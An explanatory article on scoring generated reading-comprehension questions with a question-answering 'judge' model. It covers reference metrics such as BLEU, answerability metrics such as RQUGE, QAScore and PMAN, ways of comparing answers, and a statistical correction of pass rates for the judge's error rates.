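# Using a Question-Answering Model to Judge Generated Questions, and How the Judge's Ability Limits the Score

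## Why a model's answers are used to score questions

In question generation, a computer program called a *generator* writes questions about a text. It receives a passage and usually a *target answer*, and it has to write a question to which the passage gives that answer. *RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a passage which says that Warsaw has some of the best medical facilities in Poland and East-Central Europe and is home to the Children's Memorial Health Institute. The target answer is "Warsaw", so a good question would be "Where is the Children's Memorial Health Institute located?"

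To measure how often a generator manages this, researchers often use a second model, called the *judge*. The judge reads the passage and the generated question and tries to answer it, and the question passes if the judge answers "Warsaw". The *pass rate* is the share of generated questions for which the judge gives the target answer. It is inexpensive to compute and needs no human-written questions, but it depends on the judge as well as the questions. A low pass rate may be due to bad questions, a judge that reads poorly, or a text too long for the judge to read. People use the method anyway, mostly because they have more questions than they can check by hand and because earlier automatic scores were worse.

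### Who needs the scores

Early generators rearranged the grammar of sentences by rule, and later ones learned from pairs of sentences and questions. Current language models can draft plausible questions on almost any subject, so drafting is no longer the hard part. *ActuBench* (2026), which deals with exam questions for actuaries, identifies the open problem as whether automatic checks can catch the remaining errors without a teacher's review. This problem is pressing because models produce so many questions. In *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), two models wrote around 150 to 250 questions from one 45-page document, and the researchers rated a random 75 per model by hand.

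Teachers want generated questions because they save work, but *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026) lists trust in the evaluation of such questions among the field's unresolved problems. Examining bodies have more at stake. A contractor used AI to draft 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions on California's February 2025 bar exam, and 23 of the 29 counted towards candidates' scores, the Daily Journal reported. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar convened review panels but relied on one subject expert for all 200 questions, and 40 of the questions had performance problems. The State Bar told the state's supreme court that the AI-drafted questions caused a disproportionate share of these problems, according to the Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems,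 State Bar says*.

Benchmark makers need to discard most of the questions a generator writes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark for which a model drafts roughly 200 questions a month from research paper abstracts, and around 30 pass automatic filtering and human review. Developers of question-answering models also want generated questions as training data for subjects with too few human-written questions, but a model trained on a faulty question learns a wrong answer.

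### Comparing a question with a human-written one

The older way to score a generated question starts from a *reference*: a question that a person wrote for the same passage and target answer. A program then measures how similar the two questions are. The most common measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of words. In its usual form it is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

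where $p_n$ is the share of the generated question's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference (no run counts more often than it occurs there), and $BP$ is a penalty for questions shorter than the reference. BERTScore is more forgiving. A language model turns each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lies close to those of words with similar meaning and use, and the score measures how well the embeddings of the two questions match. A synonym therefore earns some credit on BERTScore and none on BLEU.

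Mohammadshahi and colleagues compared three candidate questions with the reference question for the Warsaw passage, "Where are some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe located?"

| Candidate question | Acceptable? | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Children's Memorial Health Institute located? | Yes | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| In which city of Poland, can the best medical equipments be found? | Yes, if clumsy | 0.12 | 0.52 |
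| Where are some of the best medical facilities in West-Central Europe located? | No | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The bad question scores much higher on both measures. It asks about West-Central Europe, which the passage does not cover, but it differs from the reference in only one word. If the hyphen and the question mark count as separate tokens, both questions have 15 tokens, so there is no length penalty. Changing "East" to "West" breaks the match for one token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, which leaves matches of 14/15, 12/14, 10/13 and 8/12. The fourth root of their product gives a BLEU score of 0.80. BLEU does not account for the fact that this one word decides whether the question has an answer. The first candidate scores low because it draws on a different sentence of the passage and so shares almost no wording with the reference.

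This example is hand-picked, but *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a systematic test. Most datasets have one reference question per passage and answer. The researchers had people write a second one, following the original annotation instructions. If a similarity metric works, this second valid human question should score at least as high against the first as a machine's question does.

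On 748 examples from SQuAD, a large collection of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages, new questions written by human annotators got a BLEU score of 12.78 out of 100. A small language model trained on SQuAD got 19.53, and GPT-3.5, with ten examples to imitate, got 18.06. BERTScore ranked the three in much the same order, with the human questions last, though the gaps were under one point. The annotators then wrote another set of questions using words that the original question had taken from the passage, and BLEU rose to 27.43. The same people were writing about the same passages and answers, so the shared vocabulary most likely explains the increase. A model trained on SQuAD learns that vocabulary, an advantage the new annotators did not have.

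Nguyen and colleagues also tested questions with deliberate defects, using 96 examples from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require the reader to combine two passages. One group contained sentences that reused the reference's words but were not questions. All five similarity metrics gave this group the highest average. On ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, the non-questions averaged 0.40 and the new human questions 0.34. Questions drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset averaged 0.10, so the metrics can at least detect a question on the wrong topic.

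### The case for scoring answerability

Before these experiments, Nema and Khapra (2018) had already argued in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* that a score should track whether a reader can answer the question. They compared two broken versions of the reference question "Who was the director of Titanic?" A three-word version of BLEU gives 81.9 to "Who was the director of?", which nobody can answer, and only 36.8 to "director of Titanic?", which most people would understand at once.

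They then measured the problem by correlation, as most later work does. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together. Pearson's $r$, the usual one, is 1 if the paired scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation, while Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ depend only on how similarly the two sets of scores rank the questions. A metric's correlation with human ratings is most informative when compared with the correlation between two human raters. It tends to be low when nearly every question deserves the same rating, because there is little variation to predict.

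Nema and Khapra took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (SQuAD, a set about films and a set about images) and damaged them by deleting names, content words or function words, or by changing the question word. Two annotators rated each damaged question from 1 to 5 for answerability. On SQuAD, the two annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.82. BLEU-4 correlated with the combined ratings at 0.07 on SQuAD, −0.02 on films and −0.09 on images. None of these three correlations is distinguishable from zero.

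Their remedy, Q-BLEU, gives separate weights to names, content words, question words and function words, and mixes the result with ordinary BLEU. This raised the correlation to 0.83 on films but only to 0.23 on SQuAD, and it still requires a reference. The gain is also smaller on questions that real generators wrote. For *QGEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of 3,000 questions, 200 of them references and the rest from 14 generators, and found that Q-BLEU correlated with rated answerability at 0.11, against 0.08 for BLEU. More references help a little. When Nguyen and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the HotpotQA references, BERTScore's correlation with overall human ratings rose from 0.38 to 0.44. But paraphrases of one question do not cover a question about a different sentence, such as the first Warsaw candidate. Even so, *Generating Reading Comprehension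 Exercises with Large Language Models for Educational Applications* (2025) still reports BLEU and ROUGE.

Nema and Khapra hid the source text from their annotators, because annotators who could see it filled in the missing words themselves and called incomplete questions answerable. Their ratings therefore show whether a question is complete on its own, but *answerability* has since come to mean whether the text contains what a reader needs to answer the question clearly. By that standard, even "What is the birth date of" can count as answerable if the passage is about one person.

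### From a right answer to a sound question

The direct way to find out whether a reader can answer a question from a text is to have one try. Nema and Khapra mention a generator from 2017 whose builders fed its questions to a question-answering system and took the system's performance as a sign of quality. *AnswerQuest* (2021) states this rationale explicitly and scores its own generators this way, and *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* (2023) prompts a language model to answer the questions. Mohammadshahi and colleagues propose RQUGE, a metric that compares a judge's answer with the target answer. It scores the three Warsaw candidates 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0.

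A question is sound, as the term is used here, if the text answers it clearly and the correct answer is the target answer. A competent reader who has the text should give the target answer to a sound question, so if such a reader gives a different answer, the question is faulty. Using the pass rate to score questions also assumes that the judge is a competent reader and that faulty questions seldom lead it to the target answer. Neither assumption follows from the definition of soundness, so both have to be checked for the particular judge, text and questions.

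A pass is thus evidence about answerability, *answer consistency* (whether the correct answer to the question is the target answer) and the judge's own skill. A question can be answerable but lack answer consistency. If the target is "Warsaw", the question "Which children's health institute is in Warsaw?" is answerable, but its answer is the name of the institute, so a judge that reads well will rightly fail it. Generators make this mistake often. In QGEval, where three annotators rated every question from 1 to 3, GPT-3.5 without examples averaged 2.82 for answerability, about the same as the human references at 2.83. For answer consistency it averaged 2.16, while the references averaged 2.77. Someone who saw only a low pass rate might think GPT-3.5 writes unanswerable questions, when its main fault was asking about something other than the target. The two faults need different fixes, and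 *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has separate error labels for questions that ask for information the passage lacks and questions that miss the intended answer.

The HotpotQA experiment shows how the judge's skill affects the score. Nguyen and colleagues ran RQUGE on their new human questions, which require both passages, and on simpler questions that need only one. The simpler questions averaged 0.84 and the human ones 0.77, even though the human questions were better for this dataset. The researchers say the human questions scored lower because combining two passages was harder for the metric's question-answering model.

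Using more judges does not remove the ambiguity. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, gave 2,200 generated questions to four strong models, and all four failed to answer the same 147 correctly. It described such questions as potentially difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and sent them to people to decide which description applied.

The judge's answers don't measure much of what people want from a question. "Which city is the passage about?" would pass with any judge, but it is hardly worth asking. The second Warsaw candidate passes despite the grammatical error "medical equipments". Fu and colleagues suggest rating whether a question concerns key content, whether it is novel and whether it leads to deeper thinking, and the judge's answer measures none of these. It doesn't measure teaching value either, which *From Answers to Questions* (2025), a benchmark of generated questions for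 middle schools, assesses using teaching principles and the curriculum. Some of the 40 problem questions on the California exam did not separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. A question with a clear and correct answer can still have this problem, for instance if it is so easy that everybody gets it right.

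## How to compute the score

Scoring generated questions with a judge takes four steps. The evaluator selects the text and the target answer, runs the judge on the text and the question, compares the judge's answer with the target, and combines the results over all the questions. The choices made at each step can change the pass rate even when the questions stay the same. A few well-known metrics leave out the comparison, so their scores mean something slightly different.

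### Fixing the text and the target answer

Many newer generators choose the target answer themselves. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system in which a model reads a web document, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the document. This saves work, but the generator can now get the target wrong as well as the question. If the target is wrong, a judge that reads the document correctly will give a different answer, and the question will fail even though the error is in the target.

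Human-written targets have errors too. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, drew 200 questions from four established reading datasets and dropped 39 because the dataset's answer was wrong. It is worth checking a sample of targets by hand before running any judge.

The evaluator also has to decide how much text to give the judge. HotpotQA provides both the full passages for a question, which average 41 sentences, and the sentences that support the answer, which average 8 (Ji, Lyu and colleagues, 2022, *QAScore*). A judge given only the supporting sentences is less likely to overlook the relevant text, so a failure is more likely to come from a flaw in the question. But a short extract can hide ambiguity. For example, a paragraph about one battle won't reveal that "Who won the battle?" is unclear in a chapter about five. If students will have the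 whole chapter, the judge should have it too, at least for a final check.

### Running the judge

Older judges are often *extractive*. For each word of the text, an extractive judge computes the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there, and it returns the most probable stretch of text. This takes little compute, and the answer always comes from the text. However, an extractive judge can't add two numbers, or answer "yes" without an extra component. A *generative* judge writes its answer word by word, as chatbots do. It can handle any type of question, but it may surround the answer with extra words or draw on what it learned in training instead of on the text.

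RQUGE's judge, UnifiedQAv2, is generative, and Mohammadshahi and colleagues list yes/no questions among the kinds of data it is built for. *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* therefore seems mistaken in criticising RQUGE for using a judge that can only copy from the passage, though the criticism does apply to purely extractive judges.

A judge without **the option to reply "unanswerable"** has to answer every question, even one with no answer. Given the Warsaw question about West-Central Europe, a judge that must name a city will probably answer "Warsaw", because the passage is about Warsaw, and the faulty question will pass. RQUGE gave this question 0.0, perhaps because UnifiedQAv2's training data also included SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 extension of SQuAD with about 50,000 unanswerable questions that people wrote to look answerable.

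*Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ways to let a judge respond "no answer". An extractive judge can have an extra "no answer" output, scored alongside the stretches of text it could choose. The evaluator can instead treat any answer below a confidence threshold as "no answer", or have a second model check whether the text supports the answer. With a current language model, the usual way is to put the option in the prompt. The threshold is the simplest of these methods, but a judge's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text.

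Letting the judge reply "unanswerable" also makes failures easier to interpret. If it gives that reply, the question probably lacks answerability. If it gives some other wrong answer, the question probably lacks answer consistency. It therefore makes sense to record three outcomes (target, other answer, no answer) instead of just pass or fail. However, a judge that replies "unanswerable" too often will reject sound questions. According to Aperstein's review, BERT, a standard model of the late 2010s, reached an F1 score of about 80–85% on SQuAD 2.0. This is far below its score on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer.

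Some evaluators want unanswerable questions. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, Brehme and Jatowt (2026) generate test questions for systems that search a company's documents before answering. A good system should decline to answer if the documents don't contain the answer. To create unanswerable questions, they give the answering model only irrelevant passages, or a single partly relevant one. The target answer is then "unanswerable", and the question passes if the model declines.

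**Repeated sampling.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature 0 the judge gives nearly the same answer each time, so one run per question is enough. At higher temperatures the evaluator can ask each question $n$ times, count the $k$ correct answers, and record the share $\hat{p} = k/n$. This distinguishes questions the judge always gets right from those it gets right half the time. The estimate is rough for small $n$. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the judge's true rate of correct answers, which is about 0.18 when $n = 8$ and $p = 0.5$.

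Taking more samples reduces only random error. If the judge misreads a sentence the same way every time, all eight samples will contain the mistake. Errors in comparing the answers can also repeat. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic answer checking, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for failures across eight answers to the same problem, where 0 would mean independent failures and 1 identical ones. Some of this correlation may be due to the difficulty of the problem. Taken at face value, it means that eight checks carry about as much information as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 1.7$ independent ones.

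Liu and colleagues sample eight answers per question at temperature 1, but they use them to measure difficulty. Their reward for the generator is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right), \qquad v = \hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$$

A question that the answering model gets right four times out of eight has $v = 0.25$ and earns the maximum score of 1. One that it gets right every time has $v = 0$ and earns only 0.04, although eight out of eight would be the best possible result if the score measured soundness. The answering model here also works without the document, so its share of correct answers depends on what it already knows. *WIST* (2026) also has the model answer without the document and rewards questions most when half the answers are correct. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates medical questions from case reports, samples answers without the document too, but adds a separate grader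 for question quality.

### Comparing the answer with the target

The simplest comparison is *exact match*, which is 1 if the two answers are identical (usually ignoring capitals and articles) and 0 otherwise. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If the judge's answer and the target have $c$ words in common, then

$$P = \frac{c}{\text{words in the judge's answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{\text{words in the target}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

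where $P$ is the precision and $R$ the recall. Suppose the target is "Robert Hutchins" and the judge answers "Robert Maynard Hutchins". Two words match, so the precision is 2/3, the recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match is 0, although both names refer to the same university president.

F1 is sometimes too generous. If the target is "King Harold II" and the judge answers "King William II", two of the three words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.67. Evaluators who need a pass or a fail have to choose a threshold. Ho and colleagues mainly used 0.5, which would pass this wrong answer. They also compared F1 with people's verdicts on whether answers were correct, and no threshold worked well. The correlation was 0.45 with a threshold of 0.3 and fell to 0.24 with a threshold of 0.8.

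**A scorer trained on human ratings.** RQUGE replaces word-matching with a second model. With $D$ for the passage, $q$ for the question and $a_r$ for the target answer, the metric is

$$a_c = \text{QA}(q, D), \qquad \kappa = S(q, a_c, a_r, D)$$

UnifiedQAv2 is the QA model and produces the answer $a_c$. The scorer $S$ is RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, further trained on MOCHA, a dataset of human ratings of answers to reading questions. The raters saw the passage, the question and the correct answer before rating. The scorer takes the question, the target, the judge's answer and the passage as one string and outputs a score $\kappa$ from 1 to 5. For the Warsaw questions, these scores are rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

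A scorer of this kind can learn that "Robert Maynard Hutchins" and "Robert Hutchins" are the same person, but it needs human ratings from a similar language and subject. Its middle scores are also hard to interpret. Because the scorer reads the question and the passage as well as the answer, a 3 could reflect a half-right answer or something odd about the question.

**Asking a language model whether the answers match.** This has become a common method, and switching to it can change the results completely. Ho and colleagues had eight models answer about 4,200 questions and compared the answers with the targets in several ways. Here are the scores (out of 100) of two of the answering models on Quoref, a dataset about tracking who is who in a passage:

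| Method of comparison | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13.9 | 53.2 |
| Token F1 | 31.1 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.2 | 78.1 |

The answers are the same in every row. On exact match, Gemma scores almost four times as high as Mixtral, but when Llama or Qwen compares the answers, Mixtral is slightly ahead. On HotpotQA, Mixtral's score rises from 7.1 on exact match to 89.0 with Llama. Much of the difference probably comes from extra words and symbols. In the sample that people checked, no answer from Llama 3.1 70B matched its target exactly, often because the model wrote "93.5%" for "93.5" or added a word like "years" to a number.

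In this case the lenient scores are closer to the truth. Qwen's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts on the same answers at 0.85 on average, compared with 0.22 for exact match. Ho and colleagues also found no sign that a model favours its own answers when judging them.

Rule-based programs fall between exact match and a language model. They can recognise, for instance, that two formulas are equivalent. According to *Checking the Checkers*, such programs are almost always right when they accept a mathematical answer, but they accept only 86–93% of correct mathematical answers and 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. With such a checker, the pass rate for sound science questions would be only 35–58% even if the judge answered all of them correctly. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongful rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. *General-Reasoner*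 (2025) reports that a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of the answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted, while a small model trained for the purpose accepted 78.7%. Lists and free text caused the most trouble. Gemini also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with Gemini, not accuracy.

Rules can also be too lenient. One checker in *Checking the Checkers* accepted any answer that was off by one if the correct number was 10,000 or more. A safer design is to let the rules abstain and pass the case on. *AutoVerifier* (2026) has a rule that accepts "6.79" for "6.79Nm" if the question asks for newton metres and the answer contains a single final number, and abstains otherwise.

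When the answer is a list, the evaluator can compute F1 over items instead of words and use a language model to determine which items match. In *ListQA* (2026), such decisions agreed with human labels 92.8% of the time.

The comparing model should accept different wordings of the target answer but reject other answers, even valid ones. Most comparison prompts come from work that tests the answering model, and they can give wrong results when used to test the question. Ho and colleagues tell the comparing model to accept an answer if it matches the target or is a valid alternative. That is fair to the answering model, but it can let through questions that miss their target. For example, suppose the target is "Warsaw" and the generated question is "Which children's health institute is in Warsaw?" If the judge answers with the institute's name, a comparing model that has the passage may well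 accept it.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) scores answers to ambiguous questions against one intended meaning and against any possible meaning, and treats the second score as an upper bound. The score for a generated question should use only the intended answer. The comparing model should accept "the city of Warsaw" for "Warsaw" and reject any answer with a different meaning, even if it is true.

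*SCI-Verifier* (2025) uses a similar prompt, which instructs the model to assume that the question is valid and the reference answer is correct, and to decide only whether the other answer agrees with it. This step can't catch a wrong target, so a question passes if the judge makes the same mistake as the person or program that wrote the target.

### Scores that skip the comparison

Two older metrics use a model's probabilities and never compare a written answer with the target.

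QAScore, from Ji and colleagues, measures how easily a language model can fill in the target answer once it has seen the question. The program puts the passage, the question and the target answer together, hides one word of the answer, and has RoBERTa predict it. It does this for each word of the answer $A$ in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\text{QAScore}(q) = \sum_{w \in A} \ln P(w \mid D, q, A \text{ without } w)$$

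If a two-word answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the score is $-0.11 - 0.69 = -0.80$. The best possible score is 0.

Ji and colleagues give the example of a passage about General Pershing with the target answer "commander of the American Expeditionary Force (AEF) on the Western Front". A question about Pershing's most famous post should make that answer more probable than "What was the Battle of Saint-Mihiel?" would, because the second question has a different answer. The method needs no human ratings, no training on question answering and no rule for matching answers. It gives a score even if the judge would never have phrased the answer that way.

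But the question influences the score less than one might expect. When RoBERTa fills the gap in "American Expeditionary ___ (AEF)", it can predict the missing word from the neighbouring words and the passage, whatever the question was. This may be one reason the averages are so close together. Human questions averaged −0.985, and the worst of ten generators averaged −1.108. The score is also a sum, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones, and it is safest to compare only questions with the same target.

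The other metric uses the judge's confidence and ignores the target altogether. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, reasoned that an extractive judge should be sure where the answer starts and ends if the question is answerable. They used SpanBERT, a model that matched the dataset's answer exactly on 70.6% of HotpotQA questions. If $p_s(i)$ is the probability that the answer starts at word $i$ and $p_e(j)$ the probability that it ends at word $j$, the confidence is the geometric mean of the two for the best stretch of text, up to a maximum length:

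$$c = \max_{i \le j} \sqrt{p_s(i)\, p_e(j)}, \qquad \text{reward} = -\ln(1 - c + \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.9 to its best starting word and 0.4 to its best final word. Then $c = \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$ and the reward is 0.92. If both probabilities are 0.99, the reward is 4.6, so the logarithm exaggerates differences when $c$ is close to 1.

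This method works for questions without a target answer, such as those a generator writes from a document alone. However, the judge may be confident in a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues found that training a generator on this reward made its questions worse.

### Asking a model for a verdict

A language model can also answer the question and compare the answers in a single prompt. *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* introduces PMAN, a metric that gives a model the passage, the question and the target answer, and asks whether the target answers the question. The prompt tells the model to answer the question itself, compare its answer with the target, and then reply "YES" or "NO". The score is the percentage of "YES" replies. The program starts at temperature 0, and if a reply contains neither word, it raises the temperature and tries again.

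The researchers tested the prompt on 100 HotpotQA examples, half of them with a question and answer swapped in from an unrelated example. None of these had yes/no answers. The share of correct verdicts depended on the model and on whether the prompt included the instruction to answer first:

| Model | Answers first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 76% |
| Llama 2 70B | 88% | 98% |

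The instruction helped GPT-3.5 a lot and seems to have hurt Llama 2. Spotting a question about an unrelated passage is fairly easy. GPT-4 with the full prompt was right 88% of the time on 100 questions written by real generators.

PMAN combines judging and grading. A judge answers the question without seeing the target, so its answer counts as evidence. A grader sees both the question and the target and gives an opinion. PMAN asks the model to answer the question as a judge would, but includes the target in the prompt. The target can therefore influence the model's answer, and the model can also give a verdict that doesn't follow from the answer it wrote. Without the instruction to answer first, PMAN would be grading with a single yes/no criterion.

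An evaluator can make the judge answer without seeing the target by splitting the prompt into two calls. The first contains only the text and the question. The second contains the judge's answer and the target, with an instruction to decide whether they mean the same thing. This requires an extra call per question, but it keeps a record of the judge's answer, so a person can later see whether a failure came from the question, the judge or the comparison.

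### One sound and one faulty question

In one of Mohammadshahi's examples, the passage describes how William II of Normandy conquered England in 1066 and killed Harold II at the Battle of Hastings. The reference question asks where Harold died, so the target answer is "Battle of Hastings". The generated question "Where did Duke William II of Normandy kill King Harold II?" is sound. Another generated question, "When was King Harold II killed?", is faulty because it asks for the date.

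The RQUGE scores below are the published ones. For the other rows, suppose that an extractive judge answers "Hastings" to the sound question and "1066" to the faulty one. On the sound question, it splits the probability for the answer's starting word between "Battle" and "Hastings", so the likelier one gets only 0.52, while the final word gets 0.96. On the faulty question, it gives 0.96 to both the start and the end of the answer.

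| Score | Sound question | Faulty question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| RQUGE (1 to 5) | 5.00 | 1.98 |
| Confidence $c$ | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Verdict prompt, if the model reads correctly | YES | NO |

Both questions fail exact match, the sound one only because the judge left out two words. F1 ranks them correctly, but whether the sound question passes depends on whether the threshold is above or below 0.5. The confidence score is higher for the faulty question because "1066" is a clear answer with obvious boundaries, and the formula doesn't account for the answer being wrong.

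Other faulty questions score well under most of these methods. Mohammadshahi and colleagues report a score of 4.95 for "how long is a full moon", which their annotators rated as unanswerable. The passage gives the length of the lunar cycle, about 29.5 days, and explains that a full moon is an instant. The high score implies that the judge gave roughly the target answer, in which case a better comparison of the two answers would not have helped.

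### From single questions to a pass rate

If each question scores 0 or 1, the average is the pass rate. An average of graded scores is harder to interpret. A mean RQUGE score of 3 could mean that every question scored 3, or that half scored 1 and half scored 5. If people will filter the generator's output, the second case is much better because half the questions are usable. It is best to report the share of questions above a stated threshold, and the whole distribution if there is room.

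The evaluator must also decide how to count missing results. In the PMAN experiments, Llama 2 with the full prompt gave a usable reply to only 48 of 100 yes/no questions, even after several attempts. Its 83% accuracy covers only those 48. Counting the other 52 as errors would lower it to 40%. Filtering creates a similar problem. Brehme and Jatowt generated 600 questions from each of two document collections, and 478 and 481 remained after the automatic checks. A pass rate for the remaining questions describes the finished dataset, but it would overstate the generator's performance because it omits about a fifth of the questions generated.

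The score is also less precise when it is based on few questions. PMAN scored two older generators at 42% and 41% on 100 questions each. Each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so we can't tell from the one-point difference which generator is better. A third generator, built on GPT-4, scored 97%, a gap too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. Ten questions about the same passage also give a less precise score than ten questions about different passages, since one confusing paragraph can make all ten fail.

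### Judges and comparisons in current use

UnifiedQAv2, SpanBERT and the RoBERTa scorers date from about 2019 to 2022, when judges were fairly small models trained on reading datasets. Fu and colleagues still include RQUGE as a baseline, but their own method uses general-purpose language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to grade each question directly from the passage and the target answer.

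General-purpose models now serve as judges too. To build pairs of texts that differ in known ways, Aperstein and colleagues kept only passages on which GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least six of the original SQuAD questions. They then had GPT-4.1 remove chosen facts from the text and check that the right questions had become unanswerable. This is a sensible use of a judge because they first confirm that it can answer a question from the full text, so if it later fails on the edited text, the missing fact is the likely reason.

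Brehme and Jatowt generate questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and check them in two ways with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The second model grades whether each question is answerable and its target answer is correct. It also tests whether any single passage is enough to answer the question, since the questions are meant to require several. Questions that fail go back to the generator with feedback. People examined 100 of the final questions from each of the two collections and found the target answer correct for 92% in one and 98% in the other.

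Recent work often compares answers with rules during training, when there are huge numbers to check, and with a language model in the final evaluation. Liu and colleagues train with Math-Verify, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and with exact match for everything else, then switch to GPT-4o for their published results. *ListQA* uses the open model GPT-OSS-120B. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash because word-matching had often accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. In a small manual check, 97% of Gemini's verdicts were correct.

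## How the judge's errors change the score, and how to correct for them

If 62% of the questions pass, the share that are sound may be higher or lower, because the judge gives the target answer to some faulty questions and gets some sound ones wrong. If we know how often it makes each mistake, we can estimate the share of sound questions from the pass rate. Measuring those error rates requires human labels, though, and sometimes the same labels would give a better estimate without the judge.

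### The pass-rate equation

Let $g$ be the share of a generator's questions that are sound. The true-pass rate $s$ is the share of sound questions that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate $f$ is the share of faulty questions that it passes. Every pass comes from one group or the other, so the pass rate is

$$p = g\,s + (1-g)\,f$$

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, of which 700 are sound and 300 are faulty, and the judge has $s = 0.80$ and $f = 0.20$. The judge passes 560 of the sound questions and 60 of the faulty ones, so the pass rate is 62%.

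The equation can also be written as $p = f + g(s-f)$. The pass rate is $f$ if every question is faulty and $s$ if every question is sound, so even a perfect generator can score no higher than $s$, which is 80% here. Both rates describe the whole scoring procedure, including the comparison of answers, so replacing exact match with a language model changes them even if the judge stays the same.

The score also understates differences between generators. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for two generators, a gap of 10 percentage points in $g$ becomes only 6 points in $p$, because $s - f = 0.6$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when such a score is too high or too low. The paper covers models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes/no verdict on a yes/no fact. The pass rate equals $g$ only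 when $g = f/(1 - s + f)$, which is 0.5 in the example above. The score is too high for generators with $g$ below this value and too low for those above it.

We can also ask what the verdict on a single question tells us. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formulas for medical tests. For questions they become

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{g\,s}{p}, \qquad P(\text{sound} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{g(1-s)}{1-p}$$

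In the example, 560 of the 620 questions that pass are sound (90%), but so are 140 of the 380 that fail (37%). Discarding every question that fails would remove a fifth of the sound ones.

### Working back from the pass rate

Solving the equation for $g$ gives

$$g = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a positive result for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points,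 so the results are consistent with a rate anywhere from zero to 9%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

The formula fails if $s = f$, because the judge then passes sound and faulty questions equally often, and the pass rate is the same whatever the generator's quality. The formula can also give impossible values. With $s = 0.80$ and $f = 0.20$, a pass rate of 85% would mean that 108% of the questions were sound. A small excess over 100% may be sampling error, but a large one means that the evaluator measured $s$ and $f$ on questions unlike the ones being scored.

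### When the better generator scores lower

The most serious problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between generators. Suppose that generator B writes harder questions than generator A:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound questions, $g$ | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True-pass rate, $s$ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-pass rate, $f$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pass rate, $p$ | 0.82 | 0.575 |
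| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 0.90 | 0.95 |

B is the better generator, but its pass rate is almost 25 points lower than A's. If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates only on A's questions and uses them for B, the formula gives $(0.575 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.59$. With error rates measured on B's questions, it gives $(0.575 - 0.10)/(0.60 - 0.10) = 0.95$, so the first estimate is 36 points too low.

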